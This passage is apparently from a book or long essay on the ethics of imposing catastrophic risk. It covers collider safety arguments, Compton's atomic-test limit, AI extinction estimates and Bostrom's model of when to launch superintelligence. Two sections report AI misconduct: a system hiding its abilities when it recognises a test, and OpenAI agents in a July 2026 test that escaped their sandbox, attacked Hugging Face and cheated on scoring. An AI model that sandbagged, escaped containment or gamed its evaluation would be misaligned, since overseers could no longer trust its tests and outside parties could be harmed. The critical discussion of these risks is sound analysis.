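The builders of Lisbon before the 1755 earthquake deserve little blame, because they could hardly have known what to do. The case for blame is strongest with smallpox, since a government that refused to join the eradication campaign would have had almost no defence. Covid-19 falls between the two. Officials deserve more blame for failing to stockpile supplies than for failing to recognise a new disease in its first days. Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting, but a government could still be to blame for having stored no food.

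Role is the most difficult condition for hazards that threaten everyone. When nearly 200 governments could pay for a telescope to search for asteroids, each can wait for another to do it, like the customers in Shklar's queue. The United States has paid for most of the search, and other rich countries that benefit without contributing are in a weak position to complain about the asteroids it misses. A small, poor country may owe little more than its cooperation.

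A health ministry that bought too few vaccines may be able to show that it saved more lives by spending the money on clean water. But a small budget does not excuse a laboratory that lets a virus escape, just as it does not excuse a mill owner under the *Rylands* rule.

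## Particle colliders and the appeal to natural cosmic-ray collisions

Physicists sometimes have a better defence of a dangerous experiment than virologists, who have to guess what would have happened naturally without it. The events physicists want to study may already happen in nature. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. Its defenders replied that the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space.

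### How a strangelet might destroy the Earth

In July 1999 *Scientific American* published a letter from Walter Wagner, who worried that RHIC might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible. But in *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) recounts that Wilczek added that there was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might produce *strangelets*. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked him and three other physicists to review the danger.

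Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, and some theorists think such matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe what a negatively charged strangelet might do. It would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another. Once it weighed about 0.3 nanograms, it would sink to the centre of the Earth, and it might keep growing until the whole planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless on Earth because it would repel nuclei.

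Brookhaven's four reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, published a revised version of their report as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They point out that a disaster would require four unlikely things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, tiny pieces of it would have to last long enough to cause trouble, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and collisions between heavy nuclei would have to be able to produce it. They also thought the public had been worrying about the total energy of the collisions rather than its concentration. Two colliding gold nuclei release far less energy than a batter hitting a fastball, but they concentrate it in a minute space.

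### From the Moon's survival to a number

The appeal to cosmic rays turns the Moon's survival into an upper limit on the risk. Let p be the chance that a single collision at RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet that survives long enough to start absorbing matter. The plan was for about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, so for small risks the total chance of disaster is

R = 2 × 10¹¹ × p.

Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei from space had hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 2 × 10²² times at RHIC's energies. These collisions aren't quite the same as RHIC's. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so a strangelet would fly onwards and probably break up against other nuclei. To allow for this, the reviewers assumed that a strangelet on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive. The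 expected number of dangerous strangelets there is then

N = 2 × 10²² × 10⁻⁶ × p = 2 × 10¹⁶ × p.

If N were much greater than one, the Moon would almost certainly have turned into strange matter. Setting N equal to one gives p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and so R = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

In the first version of their report, the reviewers had used figures that gave a limit ten times weaker, 1 in 10,000, and had said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, explains what was wrong with that. The chance that no dangerous strangelet ever formed on the Moon is e^(−N), and since N is 100,000 times R, the chance that the Moon survived is

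e^(−100,000R).

If RHIC had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), or effectively zero. If RHIC's risk was 1 in 100,000, the Moon's chance was e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival would be unsurprising. The Moon's survival is therefore excellent evidence against a large risk at RHIC but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000. At 95% confidence, it rules out only risks above about 1 in 33,000. Kent suspects that the reviewers saw how unlikely the Moon's survival would be if disaster were probable, and forgot that they also had to rule out a disaster that was merely possible.

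### Exploding stars

Dar and colleagues noticed another weakness in the lunar argument. If collisions made only strangelets that moved slowly relative to the center of mass of the two nuclei, every one made at RHIC might survive while every one made on the Moon broke up. They therefore turned to collisions in space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet almost head-on, much as nuclei do in a collider. A slow strangelet made this way would drift until a new star formed around it, then destroy the star in something like a supernova.

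Dar and colleagues calculated that a typical star would have a chance of 10¹⁶ × p of containing such a strangelet. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so strangelets would destroy an average of 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year over ten billion years. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could raise this rate by at most half without anyone noticing. This makes p at most 10⁻¹⁹, and the risk from ten years of RHIC at most 2 in 100 million.

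The table gives the limits for ten years of running the collider. The last column multiplies each limit by the six billion people then alive, as Kent does.

| What survived | Collisions assumed to be equivalent | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | Iron on iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| The Moon | "Gold" (all very heavy nuclei) on iron, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
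| The Moon | Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The Moon | "Gold" on iron, at RHIC's energies | No useful limit | – |
| Stars, if strangelets destroy them quickly | Very heavy nuclei meeting in space, at RHIC's energies | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Stars, if strangelets destroy them over billions of years | The same | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

The limits are weaker for natural collisions that more closely resemble RHIC's, because very heavy cosmic rays are rare. Dar and colleagues called their result "safe and stringent" and concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. As Kent points out, that doesn't follow. At their own limit, the expected number of disasters over that period is one, so the chance of destroying the Earth would be 63%.

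Every row also depends on assumptions about particles nobody has seen. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate by looking for ways each limit could fail. The lunar limits would fail if gold made dangerous strangelets much more easily than iron. The limits from stars would fail if a strangelet lasted for, say, a second, which would be long enough to start absorbing a wall at Brookhaven but not to drift into a new star. Jaffe and colleagues accepted in their revised report that under such assumptions, however contrived, observation alone provides no completely satisfactory limit.

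### The physicists' reply

They didn't think this mattered much, because they thought theory was enough to rule out the danger. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so a stable lump should contain fewer of them, which would make its charge positive. Small lumps should be unstable, and the heat of a violent collision makes it hard for one to form. A deliberately high estimate put the chance of RHIC producing one plausible kind of dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Experiments also supported the theory. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), searches at earlier machines at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had found no strangelets. Most theories of how strangelets might form imply that those lower-energy machines were more likely than RHIC to make them.

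Kent didn't dispute any of this. He stressed that the figures in the table are upper bounds, and that if current theory is right the true risk is exactly zero. He objected that Dar and colleagues, and at first the four reviewers, had presented these bounds as reassuring in themselves. He understood that the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the first report. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again after the revision, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

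### A hundred and twenty deaths

Most people would ignore a risk of 2 in 100 million in their own lives, since it is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But the same chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 deaths on average, and Kent was confident that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel and co-wrote the paper on exploding stars, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

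De Rújula's reply has some merit, since the calculation shows only that this argument can't exclude RHIC killing 120 people on average, not that it would. But an upper limit on the risk is sufficient reassurance only if the experiment would be acceptable with a risk that high. Otherwise, the limit can't justify the experiment without support from theory.

Kent looked for a stricter standard in the rules for nuclear waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million per year, and a typical accident of the kind it had in mind would kill fewer than ten. Kent took this as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. For a catastrophe that kills six billion, the same expected number of deaths gives

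(5 × 10⁻⁶) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The limit from exploding stars, 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, is two million times the acceptable risk. Counting future people lowers the acceptable risk further. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each living for a hundred years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the acceptable risk would be about 10⁻²² per year.

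Kent considered the objection that these standards leave out the benefits of research. The chance that RHIC would lead to a discovery that saved many lives, though small, could easily be greater than 10⁻¹⁵. He accepted that this could justify taking a risk but not calling it negligible. He replied to the complaint that such strict standards would halt science by saying that nobody had seriously tried to meet them. More theoretical work and some preliminary experiments could have lowered RHIC's limits considerably before it started.

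### The asteroid test

The Moon's survival is evidence about the effects of cosmic-ray collisions. If these natural collisions are like RHIC's and are harmless, then RHIC is harmless too, and there is no risk for anyone to justify. This kind of evidence exists only where similar events happen naturally, and it is doubtful that they do in the case of AI.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed a different appeal to nature, a version of the dominant-risk argument that Kent calls the "asteroid test". In the 1990s astronomers estimated that an asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. If about one in ten such impacts would cause human extinction, the yearly risk is one in a billion, and any artificial risk below that is acceptable under the test. This makes a natural risk the moral standard, so even a dangerous collider would be acceptable if asteroids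 were more dangerous.

Only the first row of published limits in the table passes even this test. The limit from exploding stars is twice what the test allows, and the weakest lunar limit is a thousand times too high.

Kent had little sympathy for the test, though he admitted that many thoughtful people found it reasonable. He asked why one risk, which may itself be distressingly high, should justify another that we could easily avoid. Nearly everyone now alive will die of natural causes within 120 years if nothing else kills them first, but an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year without their consent would persuade no one by arguing that these deaths were hardly noticeable among the natural ones. He also pointed out that the test assumes we can't prevent asteroid impacts, or needn't try, when scientists were already working on ways to deflect asteroids.

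Another problem with the test is that its result for the same collider can change as astronomers learn more about asteroids. Astronomers have since tracked most of the large ones, and Ord later put the chance of a ten-kilometre impact at no more than about 1 in 15 billion per year over the coming century. A collider that passed the test in 2000 could therefore fail it now. It is hard to believe that astronomers' success in tracking asteroids reduces the risk physicists may impose. The test also does not limit the number of projects. A thousand projects, each with a yearly risk just below one in a billion, would together impose a yearly risk of about one in a million.

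The idea is older than the dispute over RHIC. In *Technological Risk Versus Natural Catastrophe*, a paper for RAND, the physicist Leona Marshall Libby (1971) compared the risk of death from the electrical industry, including nuclear power, with the risk from meteor falls, supernovas and changes in sunlight that would worsen the climate. She thought such comparisons could help government agencies weigh the risks of new technologies against their benefits. This is a more modest use of nature than the asteroid test, which doesn't consider benefits. It helps people understand how large an unfamiliar risk is, but they still have to decide whether the benefits justify it.

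### Black holes and white dwarfs

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, reaches much higher energies than RHIC, and natural collisions are rarer at higher energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin for the LHC's experiments with lead nuclei was about 50,000 times smaller than for RHIC. This raises their upper limit on the risk from 2 in 100 million for RHIC to roughly 1 in 1,000 for the LHC, and they recommended finding a better argument.

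By the time the LHC opened in 2008, most of the public worry was about black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this radiation. If black holes didn't evaporate, the Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions would be poor evidence that the LHC is safe, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the planet and out into space, while a slow one from the LHC might stay and grow.

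Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. They found that any black hole able to consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would consume a white dwarf much sooner, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs that are billions of years old. *Black Holes at the LHC* (2008) argues more generally that these dense stars should be in at least as much danger as we are. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, extended this approach to a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC and ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge.

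This is better evidence than the Moon's survival provides for RHIC's safety, because the stars would have stopped the kind of black holes that pass through the Earth. It still depends on theoretical predictions of how fast a black hole would grow in a star and in the Earth.

### Looking back from a planet that survived

Survivorship bias had little effect on the limits that researchers drew from human fossils, but it can matter more for colliders. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that we can't expect to find traces of a catastrophe that would have prevented us from existing. The problem is most serious for a third danger that physicists considered at RHIC, a collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Jaffe and colleagues noted that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have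 happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and inferred that RHIC's risk was at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But nobody would be here to count those collisions if one of them had caused a collapse.

The same difficulty may affect the lunar argument, because a Moon that turned into strange matter in a great explosion would probably have sterilised the Earth. It doesn't affect the argument from distant stars, because we would have survived the loss of most white dwarfs and could have noticed that they were missing.

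Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to remove the bias by using the date of the Earth's formation. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, and the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such natural catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years. They put the corresponding limit on the risk from accelerators at one in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

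According to *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, their calculation contains a fundamental error because it works only if a catastrophe is as effective at preventing a planet from forming as at destroying an existing one. That might be true of a collapse of empty space, but not of another of their examples, hostile robots looking for planets to colonise. The reply also questions whether a risk of one in a trillion is reassuring. That is a thousand times the figure Kent derived from the rules on nuclear waste.

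### What if the argument is wrong?

Michelangelo Mangano once told a conference in Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It would be a mistake to rely on that figure, for a reason that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument's being sound. Then

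P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument gives a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in a billion, and lowering the argument's estimate to 10⁻⁵⁰ would not meaningfully change it.

A disaster can be unlikely even if the argument against it is flawed, just as a bridge usually stands even if someone finds a mistake in the proof that it will. The important number is therefore the chance of disaster given that the argument has failed, and nobody knows how to calculate it. Having several arguments helps, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. If a strangelet disaster needs four independent theoretical arguments to be wrong, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is one in 100 million. But arguments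 that rely on the same theory of quarks could well fail together, and Kent warned that the limits from the Moon and stars depend partly on that theory too.

This is also a problem for Kent's standard. Physicists can hardly be sure enough of any argument to promise a risk below 10⁻¹⁵, let alone 10⁻²². Taken literally, his standard would forbid every experiment whose safety depends on theory, and a strict right against risk would forbid everyday acts such as making toast for much the same reason. I think his procedural advice is sounder than his numbers. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and people with no stake in the result to join the debate.

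### Taking the colliders to court

Wagner sued to stop RHIC in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. Both courts dismissed his claims, though the San Francisco court allowed him to return with new information. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the LHC. That September the judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction over the project, and an appeal failed in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights refused a similar request in August 2008, on the day it arrived. In February 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another because the opponents had offered no plausible evidence for their theories.

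Apart from the German judges, these courts mostly didn't consider whether the colliders were safe. Johnson (2016) explains in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that in the United States this was partly because of how the law works. People normally can't sue the federal government without its consent. One law lets them claim damages after an injury, but it excludes decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion. Another deals mainly with how agencies make rules and decide cases, and contains little about the experiments they run themselves.

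Agencies therefore judge their own risks, and Johnson thinks they are more lenient with themselves than with others. American regulators often act when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started RHIC after a report that, on one set of assumptions, could only rule out a chance greater than 1 in 10,000 of killing everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, because the second figure was an upper limit and the reviewers had other reasons to think there was no danger. But the department was paying for the machine, and the laboratory had chosen the reviewers. Johnson wants judges to examine such decisions without deferring to the agency.

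One worry about court review is that judges can't assess particle physics, and nearly everyone who can has a career invested in it. The plaintiffs weren't always reliable guides either. Wagner told a television interviewer that the LHC had a 50% chance of destroying the Earth because it either would or wouldn't. If courts had to stop any experiment that somebody feared, everyone would have the veto that makes actual consent unworkable. Yet the German ruling placed the burden on the people exposed to the risk, who had to give a plausible theory of how they might die. On most views of rights, the burden belongs to those who want to impose the risk. A court could respect that without giving everyone a veto by requiring a laboratory to show that independent experts had tried to find flaws in its safety case.

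### Three in a million

Physicists had faced a similar question in secret more than fifty years earlier. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

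About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at Compton's limit would have meant some 7,000 deaths on average. Almost none of them knew the project existed. Compton could have answered that the bomb might shorten a war that was killing far more people, which is a stronger justification than any collider has. But most of the people at risk lived in countries that had no say in the decision, and some were the bomb's intended targets. Kent notes that the interview doesn't seem to have caused any controversy.

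He was also puzzled by where the figure came from. In their Los Alamos report on the subject, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argue convincingly that the fire could not spread, but they give no estimate of the risk and nothing from which anyone could derive one. They do mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might behave in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they recommend further work.

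In April 2000 Kent put the question, through an intermediary, to Hans Bethe, a central figure at Los Alamos. Bethe thought the report had settled the matter and gave no basis for talking about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made up three in a million "off the top of his head", and called the figure "far, far too large". But Bethe was disputing the size of the danger, not how much danger Compton was willing to accept. Compton never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that Compton regarded a three-in-a-million risk of ending humanity as roughly the most he could justify.

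## AI development, the risk it imposes and the deaths it might prevent

Some people who build AI systems put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit for the first atomic bomb test, and they continue to build them. The most serious moral defence of their work is that everyone alive is already dying of age or disease, and AI might save them.

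### What the people building AI say

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with our lives. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), a senior researcher at Anthropic responded that the chance of this was more than 10%. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, gives the period as the next decade. A day later Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

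Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, describes two of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and many of those interviewed work on safety.

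Two surveys of larger groups give some idea of opinion in the wider field. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, so that each could see the others' reasons and revise their answers. They also cite a forecasting tournament that produced a much lower figure.

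| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Anthropic researcher, September 2026 | AI "could kill all humans" within a decade | More than 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Human extinction | About 50% |
| Nanda, 2026 | Human extinction | At least 10% |
| 1,489 people in the AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
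| Saeri and colleagues' experts, late 2025 | A catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasters in the tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |

These answers are about different events. For Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths (one person in 8,000) or a financial loss of $100 billion. The AI Impacts question included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The Anthropic researcher's statement is also ambiguous, because a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone might mean a 10% chance that it becomes able to, or that it does.

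Saeri and colleagues stress that their percentages summarise what experts believe and don't come from observed frequencies. People who expect a disaster may be more likely to join a safety team or answer a survey about the risk. People paid by a laboratory have a reason to play the danger down, or perhaps to exaggerate how powerful its products are. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her for that reason.

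### Why survival so far proves little

Nothing like the fossil record or the Moon's survival exists for machines more capable than people, because there have been no such machines.

Our recent survival puts only a weak limit on the risk from AI. Humanity has survived the three and a half years since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For a period that short, the one-in-ten test that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used on the fossil record rules out only a yearly extinction risk above 48%. Even that limit assumes that the risk stays constant, whereas companies release more capable systems every few months.

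Companies test their systems before release, but *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), gives three reasons why the tests can't replace a natural record. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a system will meet. A system that recognises a test may hide what it can do, so the results are trustworthy only if the system is too, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Testers also have to run the system before they know whether running it is safe.

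The second problem has already occurred. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that around 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it.

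Häggström sees a similarity between the Los Alamos physicists' call for further work and OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which was published with the model's release. In it, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources unaided, but said that fully understanding such risks would need more research. The physicists had a theory of nuclear reactions that gave them good reason to expect a safe result, whereas no comparably strong theory predicts what a very capable AI system will try to do.

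### Russian roulette or surgery

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI companies are playing "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that governments that allow this are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He compares developing superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than any person, to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. She can expect to live for some months without the operation. The operation might kill her, but if she survives she gains many healthy years.

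The sleeping victim of Russian roulette gains nothing and hasn't agreed to the risk, whereas the heart patient stands to benefit from the operation and has signed a consent form. An AI project that could cure most diseases is like the operation in that the people at risk could benefit, but like the roulette in that they haven't agreed, and each writer has chosen the comparison that favors his own view.

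Bostrom's argument is better than the dominant-risk argument, which excuses an artificial risk merely because natural risks are larger. He claims that superintelligence would remove most of the natural risk. Age, disease and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, it would help the same people it endangers, as a space agency does when it deflects an asteroid that threatens everyone. This justification seemed the most promising one for an extinction risk, so it matters whether the calculation is right.

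### A model of life expectancy

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

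(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so that x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If medicine improved much less and people could expect only 60 years, the condition would be

(1 − x) × 60 > 40, so that x < 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%.

The result depends heavily on how much we value years in the distant future. In his later models, Bostrom often discounts them by 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one today. With a constant yearly risk of death m and a discount rate ρ, the value of a life is 1/(m + ρ). At a 3% discount rate, the average life is worth 18 discounted years without superintelligence and 33 with it.

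| Life after a successful launch | Launching raises the total if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, but each year is twice as good | 72% |
| 60 years, all counted equally | 33% |

All of these limits are higher than most of the extinction risk estimates in the first table, so someone can accept both the model and the estimates and still favour launching. But the model only compares launching immediately with never launching. Waiting could be better than either, just as a patient who would benefit from an operation today may benefit much more once the surgeon has had more practice.

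### The old and the young

An average can conceal that the gamble is good for some people and bad for others. Suppose that superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 20 years to each person's life. A woman of 85 with five years left would have a 70% chance of living 25 more years, so her life expectancy would rise to 17.5 years. A child with 75 years left would have a 70% chance of living 95 more, so his would fall to 66.5. The risk at which life expectancy stays the same is 80% for her and about 21% for him.

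Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers recommend, usually strengthens the case for speed.

Ex ante contractualism would also support the launch, because the old woman gains 12.5 years from it and the child loses only 8.5. Yet it is hard to see how her need could entitle anybody to risk the child's life. She may accept any treatment, however dangerous, if she alone bears the risk. But if curing her required exposing the rest of the hospital to a 30% chance of death, no ethics committee would let the surgeon justify the treatment by its average effect on patients.

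### How long to wait

Bostrom's more elaborate models let the launch wait while researchers make AI safer. Every year of waiting reduces the chance that a launch kills everyone, but some people die in the meantime who might have lived for centuries. In the first of these models, future years aren't discounted, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after it (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. In the model, it is best to launch at once if the risk is already below this level. The table shows the formula's results for several values of r.

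| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait, if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years |

Under the formula, the acceptable risk is higher when safety research is slow, because waiting does so little to reduce the risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. This makes sense for one patient with a failing heart and no prospect of a better surgeon. But applied to a company, it means that the company may impose a greater danger when people know less about how to make AI safe.

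The waiting times also depend on an assumption that exaggerates the cost of delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 would kill 200 million of the world's eight billion people every year, more than three times as many as actually die. Bostrom needs that rate to get an average of 40 years left, but real deaths are concentrated in old age, and most people could wait ten years with little danger. With the actual death rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the formula says to launch at about 6% instead of 19%. (The figure would rise somewhat during a long wait, as the people now alive grew older.)

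Bostrom then adds the possibility that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on a company being willing to stop when its product is most valuable. It also depends on the system being harmless while it is in the laboratory, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

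### What the sums leave out

Bostrom states clearly that his model is person-affecting, and he leaves future generations to later work. This choice largely determines the answer. He notes that his 2003 paper on delays in technology showed that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile by making extinction less likely. Almost everyone now living would die during a delay of a century, but humanity might have millions of years ahead of it.

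It also measures people's interests almost entirely in years of life and their quality. Many parents would refuse a longer life if it meant a serious chance of their children dying. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, since young people also care about their parents. That reply doesn't cover people who care whether humanity continues after everyone they know has died.

*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, makes the same criticism more personal. Häggström suspects that if we asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think we were crazy for asking. He cites no survey, and pollsters haven't yet asked about this choice so plainly. It is still a fair challenge to anyone who claims to act in those people's interests.

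The simple model also omits the possibility that people could live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom later finds that a breakthrough against ageing would make longer delays worthwhile. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. His argument for speed is therefore also an argument for spending more on ordinary research into ageing, which endangers nobody outside clinical trials.

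Critics of the paper have pointed out that superintelligence might leave a few people with complete power over everyone else, which would be neither death nor rescue. In the paper's model, every launch that doesn't kill us counts as a success that everyone can share.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk x can stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. A critic in the online discussion of his paper pointed out that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth taking for 1,400 years of life, then by the same calculation it is worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In both cases each person, not knowing her fate, has a 3% chance of a very long life and a 97% chance of immediate death, but almost everyone would find the second proposal monstrous.

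The critic added that the original gamble is worse than the certain massacre in one respect. The massacre would leave 3% of humanity, about 240 million people, who could have children and rebuild, but a failed gamble would leave nobody. So anyone who rejects the massacre and cares even slightly about future generations seems to have a further reason to reject the gamble.

Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. He said it shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and that it ignores distribution and much else. This is a fair description of the model, so a company can't quote the 97% figure in its own defence, because it needs to show that the risk is acceptable.

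He also suggested two reasons for judging the massacre more harshly even if the totals are the same. One is that it would make people's fates extremely unequal. Ex post contractualists raise this complaint on behalf of the losers, and it does distinguish a scattered harm from one that falls on everybody. The other is that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue.

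This second reason brings back the distinction between doing and allowing, which helps governments more than developers. A government that doesn't ban a dangerous technology arguably allows progress, though it has also chosen to leave the developers free. The developers buy the chips, write the code and decide when to switch the system on, so if it kills people, they have helped cause the deaths rather than just allowed them to happen. They don't intend anyone to die, which makes them very different from murderers, but they can still be responsible, as the owner of a leaking chemical plant can be for unintended deaths.

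### Häggström's standard of consent

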